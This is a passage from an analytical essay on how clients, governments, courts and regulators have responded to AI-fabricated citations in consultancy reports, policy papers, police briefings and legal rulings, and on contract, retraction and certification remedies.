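The 22% comes from the payment schedule and is not an estimate of how much of the report was bad. Rishniw asked for the last instalment. If the contract had divided the fee into ten equal payments, the same request would have returned 10%.

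The sum also left out most of the costs. Rishniw had warned of damage to the department's reputation, and her staff had spent time checking references that Deloitte should have checked, but she did not estimate the cost of either. The wasted costs order in *Ayinde*, by contrast, was meant to cover such expenses.

Court sanctions often vary with candour, but Deloitte owed the same instalment whether or not its first explanation was frank. Rishniw did give Deloitte's silence about AI as a reason for repayment, noting that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients. This complicates the idea that a refund implies no blame.

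The refund showed that a client can treat a false reference as a defect in the product even when the supplier stands by its conclusions. Rishniw's other reason was that the final payment depended on a report that "met professional quality standards". Deloitte repaid the money, so no court had to decide whether she was right.

### The health workforce report in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm faced a similar complaint over a much larger fee. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* reports that the firm received C$1,598,485 between March 2023 and March 2025 for its Health Human Resources Plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which was meant to help the province with a shortage of health workers.

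On 22 November 2025 the news site The Independent reported that four of the plan's citations did not exist. The plan used them to support claims about virtual care, recruitment, financial incentives and the effects of the pandemic on health workers. Martha MacLeod, an emeritus nursing professor listed as a co-author of one of the cited articles, confirmed that it did not exist, according to paNOW's *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025).

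The province initially directed Deloitte to confirm the accuracy of the citations and literature review, and did not ask for money. Deloitte acknowledged that the four citations were wrong, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. A few days later, Deloitte Canada said that it had not used AI to write the report, but had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations, but did not answer questions about a refund, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

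The premier, Tony Wakeham, said he would discuss with staff whether to ask for money back. In March 2026 the health department told The Canadian Press that it was "reviewing options related to compensation". Five months later, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) described the state of the dispute in detail but mentioned no repayment.

The province was in a weaker bargaining position than Rishniw, partly by its own choice. It had made its last payment eight months before anyone exposed the errors, and the 2023 contract had no provisions on AI. Its health department also defended the work, telling Brake that the report's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the false citations had not affected. Saying so in public, even if it is true, makes it harder for a client to argue that it received less than it paid for. Rishniw acknowledged Deloitte's assurance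 that it stood by its findings but did not vouch for them herself.

Even a refund of the final instalment, as in Australia, would have returned a smaller share of the fee in Newfoundland. Paoli reports that the province paid in eight instalments. If they were equal, the last was worth about C$200,000, or 12.5% of the fee.

A local resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator. It replied in May 2026 that it could not consider the complaint because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company it does not register, and no member of the profession had worked on the report. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered but was not a party to the contract. A lawyer who files fake citations can lose their licence, but management consultants don't need one, so the client's contract may be the only way to hold them to account.

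### What a contract lets a client do

In common-law countries such as Australia and most of Canada, a professional supplier must normally use reasonable care and skill even if the contract does not mention it. A consultancy that leaves invented sources in a report has probably failed to do so, and the client can claim damages for defective performance. Damages are meant to put the client in the position it would have been in if the supplier had done the job properly.

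If the supplier corrects the references and the client goes on using the report, the client may be able to prove little loss beyond the cost of the staff time spent on the problem. The A$97,587 refund could well exceed what a court would have awarded the Australian department. A client can usually reject the whole job only if the failure is fundamental, and false footnotes in a 237-page report may not qualify.

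If a supplier warrants that every cited source exists and supports the claim attached to it, a single invented source breaches the warranty, and the client doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless. The client still has to show a loss unless the contract sets the compensation in advance.

The simplest protection is to hold back the last instalment. The client can then refuse to pay until the supplier fixes the work, and the supplier has to argue for the money. Both the Australian department and the Canadian province had already paid. If the Australian department had held the final instalment for two months after delivery, it would have learned of the errors before paying.

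Other terms protect the supplier. Deloitte Australia's letters to the department carry a notice that its liability is "limited by a scheme approved under Professional Standards Legislation". Such schemes cap the damages that members of a profession can owe, and in return the members must meet certain standards and hold insurance or assets to cover claims. The cap has little bearing on a refund of one instalment, but it could limit what a government recovers if it sues over the cost of an expensive decision based on a false source.

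The largest threat to a consultancy is probably the loss of future work. paNOW reports that the Canadian federal procurement agency signed seven contracts with Deloitte in 2025, together worth about C$72 million. One instalment of C$200,000 would be less than 0.3% of that. But clients may be reluctant to withhold future work. One of the seven contracts, worth up to C$1.1 million, was for advice on deploying AI. The department awarded it before Deloitte admitted the errors in Newfoundland, and defended it afterwards. It said that the work was different and that the department would act if Deloitte broke the conditions.

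### AI clauses in public contracts

Public buyers have responded mainly by adding terms about AI to new contracts. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had model clauses ready by the time Deloitte delivered its report, but the contract was already six months old. The lawyers Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (1 July 2025) described the clauses as new and noted that agencies did not have to use them.

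*The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains four clauses for services in which a supplier may use AI. The first requires the supplier to get the agency's "written approval prior to using an AI system". Another forbids the use of banned systems, and the remaining two cover quality checks and records. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no 327* describes the checks as confirming "the accuracy and reliability of AI outputs".

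Mallesons reads the approval clause broadly enough to cover a consultant's background research, so Deloitte's staff would almost certainly have needed consent to complete citations with MyAssist. Using it without consent would have been a breach even if every footnote had been correct, and the client would not have had to argue about quality. But the clause might not have changed what the staff did, because Deloitte's internal policy already required them to tell the client and they had not followed it. A contract term gives the client a remedy for undisclosed use, but the client still has to find out about it.

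The clause on checking is weaker. Deloitte says its staff reviewed the output from MyAssist, so the firm might have argued that it had met a duty to "conduct quality assurance checks" even though its report cited invented books. Mallesons says that checks rarely cure the unreliability of AI systems, but that a supplier can realistically make sure the finished product is accurate. A warranty about the sources would address that accuracy directly.

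The clauses have practical drawbacks too. An agency that insists on approving every use of AI may delay a large project, and suppliers may charge for keeping records. Mallesons also warns that the duty to hand over records applies only while the supplier is using AI on the work, so it may end before anyone questions the result. In the Deloitte case, the questions came seven weeks after delivery.

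Australia has since made some of this routine for consultancies. The Department of Finance changed the templates for its consultancy panels, the lists of approved suppliers from which agencies buy advice. An agency now states at the start whether it consents to AI. If it does, the supplier must use only approved systems, check their output and "retain detailed records". Another clause, planned under the government's AI plan, is closer to the purely contractual view. It would keep contractors fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

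Newfoundland and Labrador moved faster. It changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the first story about the health plan, and added new bidding forms in January. Bidders "must declare" all "intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The minister responsible said the province may approve, deny or modify a supplier's use of AI, and may audit it.

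Elsewhere the rules vary. When The Canadian Press surveyed the provinces in March 2026, Alberta asked suppliers to document their use of AI in case of an audit, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no provisions. Canada's federal procurement department requires suppliers to identify any use of AI in advance. In the United States, a draft clause from the General Services Administration would give contractors 30 days from the award of a contract to identify the AI systems they use to perform it, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The UK government's guidance, *PPN 017*, suggests that buyers ask whether suppliers used AI to write their bids, which is separate from using it in the work they deliver.

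Many of these rules depend on a declaration made before the work starts or soon after. Deloitte Australia's staff used AI on the citations at the end, for a task they regarded as formatting. A consultancy could declare its AI use honestly when bidding and still make the same errors, unless it also had to report new uses as they arose.

### The limits of a refund

Refunds are usually private, whereas a judge who sanctions a lawyer generally publishes the facts and the reasons, so other lawyers can learn from them. Deloitte told the press that it had resolved the Australian matter "directly with the client", as TechRadar reports. The details of that refund became public because the client was a government, subject to freedom of information requests and questions from senators. A private company refunded for a similar report would have no such duty to disclose it and might prefer not to, so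 nobody can say how common such refunds are.

Client and supplier may also both want to play down a problem. Emails obtained by The Independent show that Newfoundland officials consulted Deloitte on the government's reply to the first questions about the health plan, and Deloitte asked for "a small edit". The health minister was uncomfortable with the draft and wrote her own. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the citation review. The Australian department handled the same situation better by refusing to approve Deloitte's press statement.

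The amounts are small for a large consultancy, and will remain small if a refund is limited to one instalment of one fee. A$97,587 may be adequate compensation for the Australian department, which lost some staff time and some credibility. But it looks weak as a deterrent, because a firm that saves money by using AI on many projects can afford an occasional refund. A fixed sum for each false source, or a real prospect of losing future contracts, would be a stronger deterrent.

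A refund also goes only to the client. In Australia, Rudge exposed the errors but had no claim to the money, and neither did Crawford, who was credited with books she never wrote. In Newfoundland, the people with the most at stake were patients and health workers. Yvette Coffey, head of the province's nurses' union, said the fee could have paid for 14 full-time nursing positions for a year, according to CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use*. Even if the province had recovered every dollar, the people who relied on the plan would still have needed a corrected version.

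The supplier is not always at fault. Newfoundland's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for its schools, also contained false citations. Its authors said the errors were probably introduced within the government after they submitted their draft, and The Independent reports that the education department later appeared to agree. If so, making the authors pay a refund would have penalised the wrong people.

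Some documents have no paying client. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) describes a report on AI that KPMG published on its own behalf and withdrew in June 2026. The bank and the health service that the report misdescribed had paid no fee that they could recover, so they needed a retraction from KPMG.

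## Making the issuing body withdraw and explain: government documents

When a government publishes a fabrication, usually nobody can fine it or demand a refund. A fine would only move public money between accounts, and the readers of a policy paper have paid no fee. The remaining remedy is for the issuing body to retract the document openly and explain the error, preferably to a legislature.

The case for this remedy is that officials, companies and journalists rely on a government paper because of who issued it, and most of them will never look up its references. A formal withdrawal warns people who downloaded the first version, who would have no reason to look again if the government quietly put a corrected copy online.

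A withdrawal doesn't show how the error arose or whether the same staff have made others. Legislators can question a named official about this in public, follow up on vague answers, and compare the official's account with later evidence.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's handling of its draft National AI Policy comes closest to this ideal. After Cabinet approved the draft, the communications department published it in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, on 10 April 2026 and invited public comment until 10 June.

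According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft, and the next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. The White House had played down the errors in the MAHA report, but Malatsi called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it compromised the draft's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. On 30 April the department confirmed that it had suspended two officials,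 according to iAfrica.

On 26 May Malatsi and Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, appeared before a parliamentary committee. Jordan-Dyani said that the two officials had since acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the draft, which they had not disclosed at the time. She traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fake references had passed from that document into the policy, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was continuing.

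Her answer left the cause unclear. If the fake references were already in the Chilean document, the officials had copied them without checking. If ChatGPT invented them during translation or editing, the officials had also trusted a tool whose use they hid from their colleagues. But the hearing established that the department's review had flagged nothing before News24's story. Malatsi also admitted that the department lacked the expertise to lead policy on AI.

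The minister abandoned the draft policy in April, but it was not legally withdrawn until June. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes a Gazette notice of 12 June that withdrew the draft "in its entirety", two days after the comment period had ended. Anyone who relied on the Gazette alone could have spent two months preparing comments without knowing that the minister had abandoned the draft.

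Withdrawal also delayed the policy. In May the department planned to take a new draft to Cabinet in November and December and publish it for comment in January 2027. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was aiming to get it to Cabinet before the financial year ended in March. South Africa will probably have gone almost a year without a draft AI policy because of six known fakes in a list of 67.

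Malatsi withdrew the document two days after the first complaint. That seems drastic, but correcting only the six references would have been risky. Officials had used ChatGPT on the document without telling anyone, so he couldn't know at that point what else was wrong with it.

### The Home Affairs white paper

Within days, another South African department had to deal with a worse reference list, and it chose a narrower remedy. Cabinet had approved the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection on 3 April, according to TechCentral. A white paper sets out a government's settled policy, often before it drafts legislation.

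*Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (Mokwena, 2026) reports that News24 found faults in 102 of the 148 references. The 102 include works that did not exist, works that could not be traced from the details given, and real titles with the wrong authors and dates. About 69% of the list was faulty, compared with a known 9% in the AI policy.

The Department of Home Affairs withdrew only the paper's reference list. The text never cites the references, so the department says in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI "hallucinations"* that somebody seems to have generated them and attached them afterwards. It apologised but maintained that the body of the paper still reflected the government's position.

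The department has a reasonable argument for treating the two documents differently. A white paper mainly records what a government intends to do, and a false reference does not change that intention. The AI policy was a draft for comment, so the public needed to weigh its evidence. The department probably had a practical reason too, since Malatsi could withdraw a consultation draft with little political damage, while retracting the white paper would have reopened a policy that Cabinet had just adopted.

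The partial withdrawal left the white paper with no list of sources. If the department's explanation is right and the authors never used these 148 references, the list was probably there to make the paper look better researched than it was.

Home Affairs went further in one respect by hiring one law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. A fabrication in one document is a good reason to suspect fabrications in others from the same office, and correcting only the document that journalists happened to check leaves any others in place.

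The disciplinary results are less clear. Home Affairs suspended a chief director and a director. In November 2026 it announced that it had dismissed four officials for serious misconduct, but SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026) describes the announcement as part of a wider crackdown on corruption and does not mention the white paper. The communications department told Parliament in May that it meant to finish its own process within 60 days, and its investigation was still open in mid-June.

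### Quiet correction in Washington and Brussels

The US government corrected the MAHA report much faster. According to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025), the White House had posted a new version by the afternoon of the day the story broke. Nobody explained how the false references got in. The White House press secretary referred a question about AI to the health department, whose spokeswoman called the problem "minor citation and formatting errors" and did not answer when asked where the references came from.

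The evidence of AI use came from outside the government. The Washington Post found that dozens of the report's footnotes contained the marker "oaicite", which CISAC describes as a fingerprint of citations generated by OpenAI's products.

Quick replacement removes the false references from the official copy within hours and lets work on the policy continue. But the issuer tends to fix only what other people have already found. After NOTUS published its story, The New York Times found more faulty references, and experts told the Times that the report also misdescribed some real studies. For example, the report blamed a 40-fold rise in diagnoses among children between 1994 and 2003 on looser criteria in the fifth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which was not published until 2013.

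Replacing nonexistent papers would not have exposed that mistake. An account of how staff wrote the report might have helped readers estimate how many more mistakes to expect. The report credited Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, with a nonexistent paper. She agreed with the report's statement that depression and anxiety were rising among adolescents, but said the false citation made her doubt the evidence behind its other conclusions.

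The EU agency ENISA also issued a revised report, which CISAC says corrected "some links". About 5% of the report's footnotes were wrong, and outside researchers described the errors as AI-generated "or otherwise erroneous", so some may have been ordinary mistakes. At that rate, withdrawing a long technical report would probably harm its readers more than it helped them. A new version with a dated list of every change would warn earlier readers and keep the sound material available. Correcting only some of the errors could make things worse, because readers may assume the remaining references have been checked.

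### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

A correction works best if it comes before anyone has acted on the document. In England, West Midlands Police gave false information, some of it from an AI tool, to a group that was deciding whether football supporters could attend a match.

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to host the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group, through which the police and other bodies advise on event safety, met on 7 October to discuss the match. Two days later its chair asked the police for a clearer reason to exclude the away fans. A police commander replied on 10 October with a letter about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. On 16 October the group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend.

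After public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider the matter on 24 October, and the police wrote a longer report for that meeting. It stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two teams did not play each other that day.

Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the report for the home secretary. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies. Someone from the force told his inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

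People were responsible for at least some of the other errors. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors there were 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the higher number as a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing innocent people into the river. Dutch police said the person who went into the water, a canal, was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

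The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group had agreed to the ban eight days before it received the report of 24 October. The timing is easy to miss because the IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, says the report "underpinned the decision".

The letter of 10 October is more likely to have influenced the group. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of the letter's questionable claims about Amsterdam came from an AI search. Cooke notes that the officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but he thinks the commanders had those claims in mind when they recommended a ban.

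Cooke and the committee blame confirmation bias. The force had come to see the visiting fans as the main danger and accepted claims that fitted this view. It also had genuine intelligence of a serious risk, including calls among some local people to "arm themselves". The AI output therefore probably strengthened a recommendation the police already favoured. The group also had the AI output on 24 October, when it had its best chance to reverse the ban.

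Guildford gave Parliament three explanations of the error. On 1 December he told the committee that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the reference came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct this, saying he had learned of the Copilot search while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection.

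The committee accepted that Guildford had not deliberately misled it, since staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The episode weakens the argument for relying on legislators alone. Inspectors who could interview the staff got the right answer, but the MPs asked the right question twice and got a wrong answer each time because Guildford had not found out about the use of Copilot.

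Fox recounts that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, then told MPs she had "lost confidence" in Guildford. She had no power to dismiss him, but he retired within days. The acting chief constable apologised to members of the local Jewish community. These steps came too late to help the fans, who had missed the match two months earlier.

### Judges and prosecutors with false authorities

Judges have also issued rulings that contain fabrications, and these bind people directly. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a US federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an error-filled order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The corrected order still blocked the law, and Wingate removed the original from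 the public docket.

Neither judge explained the cause until Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. In letters Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Wingate's first response resembled the quiet replacement of the MAHA report, and an outsider again had to prompt the explanation.

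In Georgia, the false citations in a judge's order came from the prosecution. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other offences, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, opposed the request and wrote most of the judge's order refusing it. US trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign.

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court counted nine citations in that order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. At oral argument, Leslie said she did not believe the citations were in the version she had submitted. A week after the court ordered her to explain, she acknowledged using AI for the briefs and the proposed order without checking the citations, and identified 12 more bad citations in her earlier filings.

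The court vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of training. Payne's conviction stands while the trial judge reconsiders.

The court was gentler with the judge who had signed the order. It "strongly" encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully and left any discipline to other bodies. It is hard to see why a judge should vouch for less by signing than a lawyer does under *LNU*.

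### When a decision falls and when it survives

A false citation doesn't automatically invalidate a ruling. Whether the ruling stands depends largely on how much its reasoning relied on the citation and on what the reviewing court can do.

A Quebec court set out one test in April 2026. Osman, a care provider, wanted about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health body. An arbitrator dismissed the claim because Osman's representative had given notice long after a 90-day deadline. The arbitrator cited four nonexistent decisions, an untraceable article and an irrelevant real decision to show that the deadline was valid. According to Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, these made up most of the award's legal basis.

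The court annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the judge had to find a serious breach of the arbitration procedure, not just an irregularity that made no difference. He found a serious breach because the parties had chosen this arbitrator to decide their dispute personally, and the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision by basing his reasons on AI output that he never verified.

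The use of AI alone was not enough to annul the award. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, report that an award could survive if the AI use was minimal or concerned only secondary issues. Osman did not have to prove that a properly reasoned award would have reached the opposite result.

A Johannesburg court reached a different result in July. In *FJL v TGO*, an acting judge had allowed immediate enforcement of an order keeping two children at their private school, although an appeal against it was pending. The appellant then listed 11 discrepancies in the judgment. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* describes wrong citations, quotations combined from other cases, and one nonexistent authority that the judge cited five times.

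The three appeal judges nevertheless treated the order as valid, considered the appeal and dismissed it. *FJL v TGO* (Wright, Mahosi and Opperman, 2026) records that lawyers on both sides agreed the errors did not make the order a nullity (a decision with no legal effect). The ruling is therefore a weak precedent for a case where one side argues the opposite.

Judge Opperman, who wrote separately, considered a stricter rule from India's Supreme Court, which had set aside a tribunal's ruling because hallucinated material had entered its reasoning. The court held that such a ruling "is no decision in the eyes of the law". LSSA's *Professional Affairs Newsletter 21 August 2026* (2026) reports that Opperman did not follow this rule. She instead considered the merits and referred the acting judge's conduct to an outside body.

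The difference between Quebec and Johannesburg makes sense given each court's powers. An appeal court can usually examine the law itself and replace bad reasons with sound ones. A court asked to annul an arbitration award generally can't decide the underlying dispute, so it must either leave the flawed reasoning in place or send the parties back to start again.

India's rule is simpler to apply and gives decision-makers a strong reason to check. But it can punish a party for the decision-maker's mistake. Under that rule, the parent who won the school order in Johannesburg would have lost it, even though the appeal court found that the order should stand. Quebec's test avoids this when the false authorities are marginal, but the court must work out how much of the reasoning depended on them.

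The false authority was only part of the problem in a South African labour case from October 2026, so the case supports the strict rule less than it first appears. Menzi Fakude, a commissioner who hears workplace disputes, had allowed six dismissed Post Office workers to take their claims to arbitration. The Post Office was in business rescue, a process that shields a struggling company from legal proceedings while it tries to recover. Fakude relied on a judgment that supposedly let such claims continue, but the citation belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas.

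*Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reports that Acting Judge Sean Snyman called Commissioner Fakude's ruling a "nullity" and stopped the arbitration. Business rescue law barred the claims anyway, so the ruling would have been open to challenge even without the fake case. A full review was still to come. Snyman said the workers could pursue their claims once the Post Office left business rescue, so they must wait, even though they had already prepared for a hearing granted on the basis of a fake case.

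### Scapegoats and the people who approve documents

The main objection to governments' response is that they suspend the drafters and spare everyone who approved the document. South African MPs pressed this point at the hearing in May because the AI policy had passed through several stages of review before publication. Jordan-Dyani denied that the department was looking for scapegoats and said a precautionary suspension was not a finding of guilt. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and he was still the minister in September.

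The suspended officials may well have been at fault. By not disclosing that they had used ChatGPT, they deprived their reviewers of a reason to look harder at the references. But News24 found six fakes in the list of 67 without inside information, and a reviewer with a search engine could have done the same before publication. If a department disciplines only the people who failed to disclose AI use, it leaves the failure to verify the references unpunished.

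In *Payne*, the majority admonished the district attorney's office as well as Leslie, because she had filed the papers on its behalf. Justice LaGrua, joined by one colleague, dissented from admonishing the office. She argued that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff, and that this district attorney had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally.

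The IOPC's investigation of West Midlands Police comes closest to answering the objection, because it considers each person's part in the error. The IOPC alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is investigating a senior officer for allegedly failing to make sure the report was accurate. It is also still investigating Guildford, despite his retirement, for possibly failing to scrutinise the report.

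This approach is slow. The IOPC opened its investigation in January 2026. In late August it announced that it had notified Guildford, three officers and the staff member that they were under investigation, but had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

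## Checking before publication: certificates, disclosure and automated tools

Fines, refunds and withdrawals come after somebody has relied on a fabrication, and by then some of the damage is permanent. The Maccabi supporters had already missed their match when the chief constable retired. The case for prevention is that whoever files or releases a document should check its sources before a false one can mislead anybody.

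Removing a fabrication after publication can also be difficult. In *Mata*, Judge Castel attached the fake "Varghese" opinion to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, loaded the text anyway and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Lawyers use these databases to check whether a case is real, so until then a search could have seemed to confirm a fake one.

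Later remedies also depend on somebody noticing the error. A check before filing would cover the documents that nobody ever challenges.

### What the new rules make a signer state

Florida's courts have tried both certification and disclosure. The Seventh Judicial Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* required anyone who used generative AI on a filing to disclose it on the face of the document and certify that they had verified its accuracy. Other circuits had different requirements. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them all with a single rule, published in *In re* (2026). By signing a filing, a lawyer or self-represented litigant now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The signer doesn't have to mention AI, and lower courts can no longer require this.

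Under Florida's rule, signers vouch for the general merits of a filing only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague's citation has still made a false representation if the case does not exist, though the judge can choose not to impose a sanction.

The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a broader statement in June. Under its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would state that they have verified the filing's accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings (what courts decided) "are not fabricated". The rule would not cover disputes about how to interpret a real case. Judges would have to presume good faith. Before dismissing a case or holding a signer in contempt, they would also have to explain why a lesser penalty would not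 work.

California put the duty to verify citations into a statute, SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that, from January, lawyers may not file a paper containing citations they have not personally verified. The duty covers every citation, whether it came from a chatbot, a paralegal or an old brief.

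California and Florida differ on disclosure. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* describes the bill as it stood in late August, when it required lawyers to disclose generative AI use to the court for all documents they submit. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* lists mandatory disclosure among the provisions the legislature approved. The August text did not explain how lawyers should disclose AI use or whether the duty applies to California lawyers in federal court.

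| | Status | What the signer vouches for | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | In force since 15 June 2026 | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not required, and lower courts may not require it |
| Texas | Proposed; expected to take effect on 1 October 2026 | The filing is accurate, and its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Not in the proposed statewide rule |
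| California | In force from 1 January 2027 | A responsible attorney has personally verified every citation | Required |
| Fifth Circuit | Proposed in 2023, dropped in 2024 | A human has reviewed any AI-generated text for accuracy | Required, in effect, because the filer certifies either that no AI was used or that a human reviewed its output |

Another rule in California's statute, which bars lawyers from "delegat[ing] the practice of law" to generative AI, has drawn more criticism. Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer whose essay ComplexDiscovery summarises, objects that lawyers may normally delegate work if they supervise it, and that California's courts have never settled what "the practice of law" covers. A broad reading of the ban could include research and drafting. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) suggests a narrower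 reading, in which lawyers may not "fully" hand over core legal work.

The rules are weaker for the people who decide cases. California's statute forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of a decision to generative AI, but the August text contained no rule on what happens to the award if they do. The Quebec court had to settle that question in Osman's case. An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose using AI to research or draft a ruling. Legislators removed that provision and instead told the state's Judicial Council to revisit its own standard.

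### What a disclosure can catch

Disclosing AI use helps the judge and the opponent decide which filings to examine more closely. It does not show whether anyone has checked the sources, and it does not help with errors that AI didn't cause. In August 2026, in *Guerra Quezada v. United States*, the Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal of two men who claimed US citizenship. Their briefs attributed a quotation to a 1922 Supreme Court case, but the judges could not find the words in any opinion. ComplexDiscovery notes that the ruling never mentions AI. A certification rule would cover that quotation whether a person or an AI tool produced it.

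Some judges' rules also exempt legal research, the riskiest use of AI. Judge Broderick, a federal judge in New York, requires a certificate for some AI-assisted filings but not when a lawyer used the tool for research, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Schwartz was using ChatGPT for research when it invented the cases in *Mata*.

The main objection to disclosure is that it can penalise honesty. A lawyer who used AI and checked every line has to flag the filing and invite suspicion, while one who hides it draws no attention. Nor does a lawyer who doesn't realise that a search engine's summary came from AI, as Forey said might have happened to her. One local rule published by Texas Courts requires filers to list the AI programs they used and swear, under penalty of perjury, that the filing contains "no misstatements of law". A careful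 lawyer might hesitate to swear to that about any brief. As AI becomes part of ordinary legal work, nearly every filing will carry the same disclosure, so judges will learn little from it.

Disclosure is probably more useful inside an organisation before a document goes out, when reviewers can still correct it, as they could have done with South Africa's draft AI policy. A judge who reads a disclosure on a filed brief can only react to what the brief already says.

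### What a certificate can catch

A certificate is meant to make the signer stop and check. But US federal lawyers already certify a filing under Rule 11 when they sign it, so every lawyer sanctioned under that rule for citing fake cases had already given a false certificate. Commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's 2023 certificate proposal largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) favours amending Rule 11 itself.

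More specific wording may still help people who don't know that chatbots invent cases. In June 2026, UNC Law Library found that self-represented litigants accounted for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Florida's rule and the Texas proposal apply to them. California's citation clause refers only to attorneys, so it appears not to cover this larger group.

Lawyers have a discouraging record of giving false assurances about their citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, a special master (a court-appointed official who handles part of a case) could not find two of the cases cited in a brief. The lawyers refiled the brief without those two cases. Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts* reports that an associate then emailed the special master to confirm that the citations had been "addressed and updated". The new version still contained six AI fabrications,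 and Charlotin records a $31,100 sanction against the two firms involved.

In a New York state case, the plaintiff asked for sanctions over fabricated citations, and the defendants' lawyers responded with a brief that contained even more of them, while "vehemently" denying any use of unvetted AI. Ropes & Gray reports that they later admitted using AI and not reviewing that brief, because they considered it a minor matter. Requiring them to sign a certificate probably would not have stopped them.

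A false certificate makes the signer easier to punish. Under Florida's rule, a judge need only ask whether the case exists, not whether the lawyer's research was reasonable. But this helps only with sanctions, which come after the filing. California's version may be gentler, since its sanctions procedure gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a challenged paper.

### Attaching copies of the cases

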